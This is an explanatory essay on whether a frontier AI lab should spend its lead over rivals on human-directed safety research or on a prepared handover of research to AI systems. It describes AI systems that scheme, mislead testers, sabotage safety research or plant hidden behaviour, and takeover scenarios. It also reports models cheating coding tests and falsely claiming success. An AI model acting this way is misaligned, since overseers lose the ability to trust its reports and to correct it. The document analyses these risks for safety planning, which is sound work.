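# Spending a Lead over Rivals to Keep Humans Directing Frontier AI Research

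## What a lead is and how it could keep people in charge of research

Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability, increasingly use those models to do their own research. The most advanced lab's lead is the number of months its nearest rival would need to reach its present level. To spend the lead, that lab would deliberately move more slowly than it could, let rivals close part of the gap, and use the time for safety work. Some writers call this "burning" the lead.

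Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its newest model can plan, run and interpret experiments with little help, and the managers find that research would go several times faster if the model ran it. Their staff could not follow work at that speed. The managers can automate fully, or they can keep research slow enough for people to understand while the rival catches up. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a similar dilemma for AI leaders, who might fall behind if they slow down or lose control if they press ahead. By its own account, OpenAI has not reached this point. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy.

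### Research that people direct

The safety work at issue is mostly alignment research, which tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody can check it. Success is hard to verify. A lab can mark a model's answers to coding problems, but a scheming model, one that hides its aims and deliberately misleads its testers, would pass the tests and might behave differently afterwards. So researchers work partly with stand-ins, which are models they train to misbehave under certain conditions, and see whether their methods detect or remove the behaviour. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a proposed plan for a leading lab, mentions one model that voices conservative political views only when it is confident that its user is conservative. Someone then has to judge, without a test score to settle the question, whether that model resembles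 a real schemer closely enough for the result to carry over.

People can direct such research while AI does nearly all the labour. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The project measured progress across the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. A group of AI agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings with one another, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, since two people working ordinary hours for a week put in about a tenth of that time. The result also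 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents' work was human-directed research by this report's definition, even though no person designed their experiments.

 In human-directed research people choose the questions, judge the results and make the decisions, however much of the work AI does.

In automated AI research, people no longer give most of that direction. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a scale for how automated a task is, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, the AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

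At level 4, people may be directing research or merely signing it off. Anthropic rates its model Claude at that level for 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite this figure in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* and warn that people can approve output without understanding it, which makes their approval empty. They propose that independent auditors question the staff responsible for a piece of work, without AI assistance, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate. If nobody on the team could explain the work, it would stop until somebody could. The proposal is untried, but it would give outsiders a way to test whether research is human-directed.

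The step beyond level 5 on single tasks is handover (some sources say "handoff"), when a lab lets AI systems run research and strategy as a whole, including building their successors. A lab may reach handover without deciding to. The roadmap predicts that companies will keep scaling up until people are too slow to track developments, leaving the AI systems in charge in practice. It describes a deliberate, well-prepared handover as safer.

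### Why people become the slow step

Faster machines don't make people read, check or decide any faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 80 go on writing code and running experiments and 20 on choosing the question, reading the results and deciding what to do next. If AI cuts the 80 hours to two, the project takes 22 hours and runs about four and a half times faster. Even if AI cuts them to nothing, the project still takes 20 hours, so it can run at most five times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into it, with human review becoming the constraint as Claude writes more code. To go more than five times faster, the lab in this example would have to cut the 20 hours, which means less human judgement per result.

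The volume of work already strains the people who review it. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. More than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that an intervention does not show that the person understood the code. They also found that human review comments per line fell in leading open-source AI projects as code output rose.

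People may also lose understanding they don't use. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and debugging. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. This is one person's impression, but he works at a lab where the change is under way.

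*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen this gap because AI systems may introduce more errors while fewer people remain to catch them. One remedy, recommended in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), is to set clear limits on how far AI may accelerate research, with oversight requirements that rise with the acceleration.

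More capable AI would not necessarily relieve the shortage. The roadmap predicts that human understanding will limit safety research even when a lab can keep its AI systems under control, because people would have to hold a smarter system back until they had checked its work. This check matters most in safety research, where a misaligned system would have a motive to sabotage the results or plant hidden behaviour in its successor.

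It is harder to say how much speed the lab gives up by keeping people in charge. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines SlowCorp, a company with the same computing power as an ordinary lab but a fifth of the staff, all working 50 times slower. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to make far less progress than the ordinary lab should also expect a lab full of very fast automated researchers to make far more. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would nearly keep up, because computing power matters more than labour, should expect automation to speed up research only modestly, in which case keeping people in charge would slow the lab only a little. Experts disagree about this. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers foresee a rapid acceleration that leaves people less able to understand and control AI, while others see the use of AI in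 research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

### Measuring a lead

The simplest measure of a lead is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level. Analysts often estimate it from past releases, by counting the months between the leader's release of a model and the follower's release of an equally good one. A second measure is capability, which compares the two labs' best models on the same tests on the same day. A third is computing power, which compares the chips each side can use to train models and run experiments. It is a better guide to how fast each side will move than to where each stands.

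The measures can diverge widely, as they do for the United States and China. In an essay on competition between the two countries, Anthropic claims a substantial lead in computing power for the democracies, but ratings of capability look much closer. The Arena leaderboard asks people to vote between models' answers and rates the models on a scale like the one for chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Arena scores of 1,503 for Anthropic and 1,449 for the Chinese company Alibaba as of March 2026. On a chess scale, a 54-point difference means that voters would prefer the leader's answer about 58% of the time. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) attributed the closeness partly to distillation, the training of smaller models to mimic larger ones, which he said lets Chinese labs make up for their shortage of computing power.

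If he is right, the lead in months depends on whether the leader releases its best models. A follower that learns by copying stays close while the leader keeps releasing models, but may fall far behind once the leader keeps its best model to itself. Release dates can therefore be a misleading measure of the lead, especially because labs use some models internally before releasing them.

That comparison also mixes two kinds of lead, as many sources do. Anthropic's claim about computing power concerns a group of countries, whereas the ratings compare single companies. A company's lead is its distance from the next company, which may be in the same city, while a country's lead is the distance between its best lab and the best lab abroad. In the opening example, the lab might be six months ahead of an American rival and a year ahead of any Chinese one, but it could spend only six months of that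 year unless the American rival slowed down too.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, bases different strategies on the two. In his Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C (a name the forecasting group AI Futures Project also uses), a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. The roadmap assumes one to twelve months for Plan C and counts both American and foreign companies as rivals. These ranges are planning assumptions, not measurements. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes the national version of the argument, proposing to extend the American lead over China to gain more time for managing risks.

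Calendar months are also a misleading measure of a lead when labs move at different speeds. A progress-month, which corrects for this, is the amount of AI progress made in one month at the pace that held before AI systems automated research. A lab's research pace is the number of progress-months it makes in one calendar month. A rival six progress-months behind would reach the leader's present level in six calendar months at a pace of one, or in six weeks at a pace of four. Progress-months can also measure how much progress a lab gives up by slowing down. If the leader could move at a pace of six but holds itself to two so that its staff can follow the research, it gives up four progress-months every calendar month.

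### The argument in steps

With these terms the case for spending a lead on human-directed safety work comes down to five premises:

1. The lab is ahead of every rival.
2. It slows down so that people can direct the research, and this costs it time.
3. Its rivals do not slow down.
4. The work that people do in that time makes the next step safer, whether that step is a more capable model or a handover.
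5. The lab resumes before a rival overtakes it.

If all five hold, people stay in charge of frontier research for as long as the lead allows, and the best-prepared lab is still the first to take the next step.

Whether a leading lab has time to slow down depends on the size of its current lead. A lab only weeks ahead could hardly finish one round of careful experiments before it had to speed up again.

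Even with a lead of many months, the lab has to be willing to slow down, and people disagree about whether leading labs ever do. The roadmap assumes a leader whose management would make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but it expects much less reasonable behavior in practice.

A lab needs a lead because its rivals would keep going if it slowed down. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab alone would merely change who leads, according to The Next Web, and it wants a mechanism that would let several labs verifiably slow down together. Supporters of an agreed slowdown would rather get rivals to slow down too than plan for them to keep going.

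The claim that the extra time makes the next step safer draws the most varied objections. A few months may be too short, or may come before AI systems are capable enough to help much with the research. Supporters of a handover would spend the time preparing AI systems for it, and those who want to keep the lead doubt that the safety work justifies giving up part of that lead. The roadmap says that its plan does not ensure a high degree of safety and that the most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. It recommends the plan as the best use of limited resources.

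A lab that slows down and plans to speed up again just before a rival catches up has to know how quickly the rival's automated research could erase its lead. The lab can only estimate the rival's pace from outside.

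## The case for building a lead and spending it on safety

A leader whose rivals are close behind has little time to be careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), which asks whether AI developers should share their work freely. If everyone has the same algorithms, and perhaps the same code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. He argued that such close competition could leave the leader unable to pause.

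Bostrom was concerned with the control problem, which most researchers now call alignment. Part of the solution may depend on the details of the particular system, so nobody can finish it until that system is mostly built. Suppose this work takes six months after everything else is ready. In a tight race, a team that spends those six months on it may lose its lead to a less careful team, along with its influence over what happens next. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree not to.

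A tight race also discourages safety measures that make a system less useful. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer barely ahead would lose its lead by accepting that slowdown, but one far ahead could accept it until someone found a control method that slowed the AI less. It might also use the time to secure an agreement that stopped others from launching faster, unsafe AIs.

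Bostrom did not conclude that wide leads are good. A close race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and he noted that Elon Musk had given this as a reason for founding OpenAI. He also did not predict that a developer far enough ahead to pause would do so.

### The surgical pause

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. *Pause For Thought*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a debate that year among people who all considered AI dangerous. The organisers could find nobody to defend the pause as the letter proposed it. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so AI progress would jump when it ended, whereas gradual progress lets people find faults in simpler systems first. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply, and would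 lose ground to the rest.

Supporters of a "surgical pause" try to repair this proposal by choosing when to pause and for how long. They would start just before someone builds dangerous AI, because alignment researchers learn more from experiments on advanced models, and they would pause for almost as long as their lead. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away, so the right length is 1.9999 years. That gives researchers as much time as possible while the West still finishes first.

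Such a plan depends on how close the leader is to dangerous AI and how far behind its nearest rival is, and nobody can measure either exactly. A lab that pauses too early uses up its lead studying models from which it learns less, and reaches the dangerous stage at the same time as a rival. If a lab believes it is 24 months ahead when it is really 18 months ahead, and pauses for nearly 24, its rival gets almost six months in front. Alexander reported that supporters would be very conservative about both estimates, but caution can also cut safety work short. A lab that fears its two-year lead might really be 15 months would have to resume within 15, and would forgo nine months of safety work if its first estimate was right.

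A lab can spend its lead by slowing down instead of stopping. If it stops, a 24-month lead lasts 24 months. If it moves at half its rival's pace, and that pace stays constant, the gap closes by half a month every month and the lead lasts 48 months. But by then the lab has built systems 24 months beyond the ones it started with. A lab that holds research to a speed people can follow spends its lead gradually, which makes it harder to say which systems the extra time made safe.

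In theory a single leading lab could carry out a surgical pause without any agreement, though Alexander thought cooperation would allow a longer one. He noted that OpenAI and an earlier DeepMind had promised something similar, "with varying levels of believability". Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same debate, pointed out that rivals' progress limits how long a pause can last. As they catch up, political pressure to resume grows and a gradual restart becomes difficult. She was arguing against a pause imposed by governments, but her objection seems to apply more strongly to a plan that uses all but the last hours of a lead, since it leaves no time to restart slowly. Chips would also have improved for two years by the end of the pause.

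Alexander was willing to consider a surgical pause, or a weaker version if other countries would not join. He was less sure about waiting for more advanced models, because the few alignment researchers he had asked told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

### From a lab's lead to a country's

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just spent a year on alignment research at OpenAI, made the argument about states in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, the lead belongs to the United States and its allies, and the main rival is China. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which automated research takes AI from roughly human level to far beyond it, perhaps in less than a year. He thought that at some critical moment in the middle, the leader might have to delay by six months to get more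 assurance about safety, or move a large share of its computing power from improving its models to alignment research. A healthy lead would let it "cash in" part of its margin to do so.

A six-month delay would use a quarter of a two-year lead, but it is three times as long as a two-month lead. Aschenbrenner expected that with a lead of only two months, the United States would race through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's, unable to slow down for key decisions.

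He preferred a lead to a treaty because he thought a treaty would be unstable. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But a country that secretly broke an agreement on AI might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would negotiate later, once the United States was clearly going to win, and offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation. The lead would then give the United States bargaining power as well as time.

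But the premise that rules out a treaty also counts against a delay. If being months behind could mean being behind forever, a government will be reluctant to give up six months, even from a two-year lead, especially when it is unsure how close its rival is. A country might also lose its lead to theft, and then it would have none to spend on a slowdown. Aschenbrenner warned that security at American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model itself.

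### Amodei's security buffer

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* for using the extra time on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal workings. A deceptive model could pass tests of its behaviour, so he wanted a reliable way to look inside it as an independent check on whether training had worked. Researchers at Anthropic had identified more than 30 million "features", patterns that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

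Dario Amodei argued that interpretability would probably become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, but that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive much sooner, in 2026 or 2027. He thought effective, well-enforced controls on chip exports to China could give democratic countries a lead of one or two years. They could then spend part of that lead putting interpretability on a firmer footing before building truly powerful AI, and still get there first. Without the controls, he expected the United States and China to reach powerful AI at about the same time, with competition making any slowdown essentially impossible.

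Part of a two-year lead would not give interpretability enough time to mature on Amodei's dates. Five to ten years from April 2025 is 2030 to 2035, at least three years after the latest date he gave for powerful AI. But Anthropic was also aiming for tools that reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and Amodei held that every advance in interpretability helps somewhat, so a partly finished method is still worth having. The case for the buffer therefore depends on how many model problems a partly finished method can detect.

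It also depends on companies being willing to slow down. In a footnote, Amodei wrote that he was "quite skeptical" that any slowdown to address risk was possible, even among companies within democratic countries, because so much money was at stake. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make one just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. This is close to circular, because the slowdown is supposed to give interpretability time to mature, but companies would probably agree to it only after interpretability had found something alarming. Early results might be enough to persuade them. Export controls would not, because they do nothing to slow a leading American lab's domestic competitors.

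### Holding the lead or spending it

By 2026 the argument for a longer lead had become more detailed, but the promise to spend it on safety had weakened. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic says the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Amodei gave the same range a year earlier, although Anthropic puts the current gap at "several months" or more. To widen it, Anthropic wants governments to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and deter labs from using distillation to copy American models.

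The essay's safety argument resembles Bostrom's. If Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic supports this by noting that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American leader, but they are little evidence about whether an American lab would be more careful with a larger lead, as the safety argument assumes.

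Nowhere in the essay does Anthropic promise to slow down. Its stated objective is to build and maintain a lead, and in its favourable scenario for 2028 that lead is still growing, which would hardly happen if the leader were spending it. The scenario mentions "breathing room", but this is time for democracies to set rules and norms. Governments could do that while the labs went on at full speed. Anthropic also describes the competition as an ongoing contest without a finish line, whereas the earlier proposals each had a critical stage at which to stop and do the safety work. (Anthropic's policy on pausing its own development is a separate matter.)

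The policy recommendations come somewhat closer to a plan for spending the lead. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, with several colleagues, propose to extend the American lead over China from about eight months to potentially more than two years. They cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months, and expect tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to add "several" more. To pass two years, the chip controls and the other proposed measures, such as making data centres easier to build, would together have to add at least nine months.

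Fist and Khan want to use the time a lead provides to manage risks, strengthen society's defences and negotiate from a better position. They also describe a possible slowdown, for which the government would first define thresholds at which automated research poses severe risks. If a lab crossed one, the government would consider giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan are not certain whether such "pacing" would do more good than harm. For now, they are committed to extending the lead and preparing ways to use it.

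Some of the benefits they describe need no slowdown. When Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities, the partners could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Fist and Khan expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model of that strength widely by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. Using a lead this way protects people from attackers who acquire a capability later. But if the leader's own model is misaligned, the danger begins when the leader builds it, and the leader can gain time to deal with it only by slowing down.

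### Whether people can turn months into knowledge

All the proposals to spend a lead assume that people can turn extra months into knowledge about safety. Amodei offered recent progress as evidence. By April 2025, he wrote, researchers could identify millions of the concepts inside a model and trace its reasoning through a small number of internal steps, neither of which they could do a year earlier. He also described an exercise where one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that people can find a fault when they know there is one, but a lab deciding whether to resume would have to judge whether any faults remained.

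Aschenbrenner was less confident that people could keep making such judgements. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, part of Situational Awareness, he imagined an AI system writing a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented. A person would have no idea whether the code contained a hidden way in for attackers. He thought judging work was easier than producing it, since he could take months to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's was any good. But this advantage runs out, and he noted that the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not reliably detect deliberate misbehaviour by GPT-4. He also found it surprisingly hard to devise trustworthy measures of alignment, and without them a lab would not know whether it was safe to continue.

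Suppose a lab catches its newest model misbehaving in a test and adjusts the training until the misbehaviour stops. Its automated researchers report that the alignment scores look good, but the staff do not fully understand why. With a lead, they can take another six months to decide whether to resume. Those months will help only if they have an experiment that would come out differently if the model were still misaligned. Otherwise the lab will know little more when its lead runs out, which is a difficulty for any plan to pause and then resume.

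When Bostrom wrote, people did nearly all AI research, so a month's pause meant a month of human work on safety. Aschenbrenner was planning for a time when they no longer would. In his plan, researchers would first use human supervision, AI assistants and careful experiments to align systems somewhat more capable than themselves. If they were confident they could trust those systems, they would use them to automate the rest of alignment research. He did not expect AI to fully replace human decision makers at that stage. They would still have to decide whether the systems could be trusted, which would take some of the months in a lead.

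## The case for spending the lead on a safe handover to AI

In Aschenbrenner's plan, AI systems eventually take over most alignment research. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project have worked out how a lab with a short lead could reach that point. Their alignment roadmap is the most detailed published plan for Plan C. In it, people direct the research for most of the lead while preparing AI systems to replace them.

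The roadmap supplements *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. The scenario's six writers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Two of them, Greenblatt and Larsen, wrote the roadmap mainly for a company that has to manage without such help from governments. They describe the roadmap as a very rough draft.

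The managers in this scenario have a lead of one to twelve months and would give up months of it for safety. But they still lean towards going ahead, and would accept a large risk of an AI takeover to improve their chances of winning. The plan therefore has to suit people who take the danger seriously and also want to come first.

### From preparation to the pause

The roadmap has four phases. In the preparation phase, which has already begun, AI systems are too weak to pose a major threat to humanity directly and do not yet transform safety research. This phase ends when AI speeds up research labour more than threefold, or can do virtually all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Progress would speed up less than labour, because experiments also need computing power.

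In the next stage, mitigation, models are capable enough that a scheming one could do serious harm, but they are also very useful for safety work. The lab tries to get as much safety research out of them as it can while guarding against sabotage. It also tries to gain time, perhaps by using AI to develop ways of checking that countries are keeping an agreement, or by demonstrating the dangers to governments that could slow its rivals down.

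Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI to speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety results are harder to check. In one of their estimates, if AI speeds up ordinary research labour by a factor *s*, it speeds up safety research by *s* to the power of 0.6. Safety research would then go about 1.9 times as fast when AI speeds up ordinary research labour threefold, and about five times as fast when the speedup is fifteenfold. They put the average speedup of safety research between those two points at about threefold.

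The pause comes next and uses up most of the lead. The lab stops making its models more generally capable and works on making its existing models trustworthy and good at safety research. The pause ends at handover, and in the final phase the AI systems decide how to proceed.

### Why the pause comes where it does

By default, the lab pauses once it has a model just capable enough to take over its research if the model were aligned. Such a model could automate both AI research and the continuing work on safety, perhaps after some narrow improvements. The threshold concerns only ability, so a model that crosses it may well be misaligned, and the lab uses the pause to check for misalignment and correct it. Larsen's rough 80% range for how much AI would speed up research at that point is 5 to 100 times, so it is very uncertain how fast a rival that reached the same point without pausing would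 move.

Proponents want to pause this late because each month would then produce more safety research. By their formula, a three-month pause would yield about as much safety work as six months at the old pace if taken at the start of mitigation, and about 15 months' worth if taken once AI had sped up research labour fifteenfold. Researchers would also be studying the kind of system they need to trust rather than a weaker one. The argument depends on the danger before the threshold being fairly small if the lab restricts and monitors its models. The formula is also a guess, and if people have to check everything, the gain from waiting could be much smaller.

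Pausing even later would help less. Human understanding would already be limiting the research, so a smarter system would add little, and it would probably also be more likely to scheme.

The authors would pause earlier in several cases, such as when a lab finds that it can no longer control its models well before they reach the threshold. Even then, they think total risk is probably lowest if the lab accepts some danger early on to save time for the handover. A lab with a large lead could pause both before the threshold and at it, but they consider a lead that large unlikely in Plan C.

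Poor security can also let American labs slow down early while keeping almost all of their lead. If Chinese labs progress mainly by stealing American models and methods, they will also slow down when American labs slow down together. One suggestion is that American labs in that situation might simply go at whatever speed China would reach on its own.

They would continue past the threshold if the AI systems' ability, rather than people's understanding, turned out to limit safety research. They would also continue if the lab had a method it was confident would prevent scheming in stronger models but had not finished preparing for handover. If a lab's managers would not stop, its safety team might have to work on whatever model the company trained next.

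The length of the pause depends on similar judgements. Signs of scheming, or slow progress in preparing the systems, are reasons to pause for longer, while evidence that a rival is close is a reason to finish sooner.

### Keeping part of the lead for afterwards

The lab cannot spend its whole lead on the pause because its AI systems will need some of it after handover to build successors that are also aligned. If rivals leave them no time for that, they will face the same choice between care and speed that the lab's managers faced.

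Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways that the AI systems might deal with rivals. If the systems find a reliable way to align more capable AI that takes few extra resources, they can give it to the rivals, who would have little reason not to use it. If the method takes many, rivals in a hurry may refuse it, and the leader would have to outrun them. The leader could also press for regulation that binds the rivals, or sabotage them. Greenblatt and Larsen include in that last option the possibility that the leading company takes over the world. Someone who fears what one company might do with superintelligence would not consider that outcome safe, even if the company's AI obeyed it perfectly.

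Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives the fullest argument for handover. In it, Greenblatt discusses how much time the AI systems would need. They would divide their effort between becoming more capable and keeping their successors trustworthy. He thinks the second task might take negligible extra effort or ten times as much effort as the first. In the latter case, a rival with the same computing power that ignored safety would put eleven times as much work into capability. So a careful AI system might need a large lead, or need to slow its rivals down.

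If the handover starts well, Greenblatt gives the AI systems "a pretty high chance (>90%?)" of managing the risks with a lead of about a month. He adds that people will probably not know how much time the systems need and will have to guess how to divide the lead. A lab six months ahead that kept one month for the systems would have five for everything before handover. A lab one month ahead, the bottom of the roadmap's range, would have no time left for a pause.

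### Why hand over, and why so early

Greenblatt uses "handover" to mean an almost complete transfer of control to AI systems, which would run research and strategy and deal with threats from outside the lab. People would keep control of longer-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, and the systems should remain willing to accept correction from some group of people or some institution. He thinks a lab could rely on AI for only some tasks before going this far. People might keep making the strategic choices for a while, for example, if the systems were weak at strategy.

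Greenblatt argues that it will become increasingly hard to compete without deferring to AI, and that beyond some level of capability people will no longer be able to control a system that works against them. If the lab will have to trust its AI eventually, it should begin with a system that is less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. A system about as capable as top human experts would already be very fast. Greenblatt suggests it might run more than 30 times faster than a person, so the lab would gain much of the speed it wanted without building anything smarter.

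The first systems would not need to be perfect. Greenblatt hopes for what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each system understands its own faults well enough to build a slightly better successor. Errors would then shrink from one generation to the next, but they may grow if the first system is not good enough. He is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how easily a lab could get into it. His tentative target is a system that matches the best human experts in safety research and strategic judgement, and stays aligned over the equivalent of years of work.

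A lab might prefer to hand over to a stronger system that would finish sooner. Suppose people need three months to make the handover safe, and the AI systems then have to do work that would take human experts two years. At 20 times human speed that work takes about five weeks, and at 500 times it takes a day and a half. The stronger system shortens the whole process from a little over four months to about three, which matters with a six-month lead. But Greenblatt notes that the weaker system can itself decide to build a stronger one, after far more analysis than people would have had time to do.

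Greenblatt and Larsen take a different view of human judgement from the proposal to keep people in charge for as long as the lead allows. They expect companies to make their models too capable too quickly, but to hand over too late, out of "a misplaced desire to keep in the loop". These two mistakes go together. Suppose two labs reach the threshold on the same day. One stops making its model more capable, works for four months on making it trustworthy, and hands over to it. The managers of the other find handover frightening, so they keep people formally in charge and go on training. Four months later they have a much more capable system that is more likely to be scheming, and a staff who approve its work without understanding it.

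Greenblatt therefore objects to labs that put off preparing while their models keep improving, not to a slowdown that gives people more time to prepare. Someone who wants to preserve human direction could accept that criticism and conclude instead that the second lab should have stopped training. The criticism supports handover only if stopping for long enough is impossible, which the roadmap assumes by giving the leader at most twelve months.

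### Whether anyone can tell that the systems deserve trust

The lab has to decide by the end of the pause whether its systems are fit to take over. Greenblatt's post mostly sets aside the hardest part of that decision. He assumes that someone has separately made sure the systems are not schemers, which he says is a large fraction of the difficulty.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even then. They consider a chain in which each generation of AI helps to produce the evidence that the next one is safe. At each step, someone has to use that evidence to estimate how likely the next system is to be scheming. This involves tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a stand-in implies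 about the real system, or combining many results that may share a mistake.

Suppose ten studies each find no scheming, and each has a one-in-five chance of missing it if it is there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a one-in-ten chance of being false. If every study would miss the scheming when the theory is false, the chance that all ten miss it is at least one in ten. The lab would then be wrong to feel safe, even if every study was competent. People can make this mistake too, but copies of one model share their training, so they are likely to share more blind spots than a group of human researchers.

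Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find for other reasons too. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Their example is a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being studied that it is in a test. And because the agents produce so much, reviewers may have to hurry.

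Proponents cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already pass off bad work as good. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. The testers caught these errors on tasks where they knew that any claim of success was false. The argument depends on the errors that reviewers miss, and nobody has comparable figures for those.

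Other sciences recover from their errors because somebody eventually finds them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a substance called the aether carried light, but the field dropped the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. A lab that hands control to a misaligned system because of a similar error may not get a chance to correct it.

Because people may not be able to check the systems' most important work, Greenblatt expects to test them on difficult problems where people can find out the answer, and then rely on the same abilities carrying over to problems where they can't. The roadmap suggests, for instance, giving a model only what people knew in 2005 and seeing whether its ideas about AI strategy make sense in hindsight, or asking it to rediscover unpublished safety research. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments with research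 finished after a model's training data ended. But they point out that people can't directly measure how well an ability carries over to a task if nobody can judge performance on that task. They see two ways forward, a better theory of how abilities carry over or better methods for breaking hard judgements into easier ones, but think both have serious unsolved problems.

This objection also weakens the case for keeping people in charge, since they direct research with the same flawed judgement. It is a stronger objection to handover because a mistaken handover is much harder to reverse. While people are in charge, they can still act on a result that worries them, but after handover they depend on systems they approved under time pressure.

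### What the authors mean by recommending it

Greenblatt's figure of over 90% is consistent with the roadmap's conclusion that an AI takeover is arguably its most likely outcome, because the figure applies only after a good start. Most of the danger is that the lab won't get that far, either because a disaster happens before handover or because the systems it hands over to are less trustworthy than they appear.

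Greenblatt says that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks" and that gaining more time would be highly preferable. Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, report that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also worked on *AI 2040*, thinks alignment is probably solvable but not in three months. He does not expect people to solve it in time. So the people behind the roadmap would rather have governments secure extra years. They recommend the plan to a company that has only months because they think the company's other options are worse.

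Greenblatt would have the lab hand over once his best guess was that handover was better than those options, and he accepts that doing so may be extremely risky as time runs out. Suppose the managers put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they hand over today and 70% if they wait and a careless rival gets there first. By this rule they should hand over today, despite the 50% risk.

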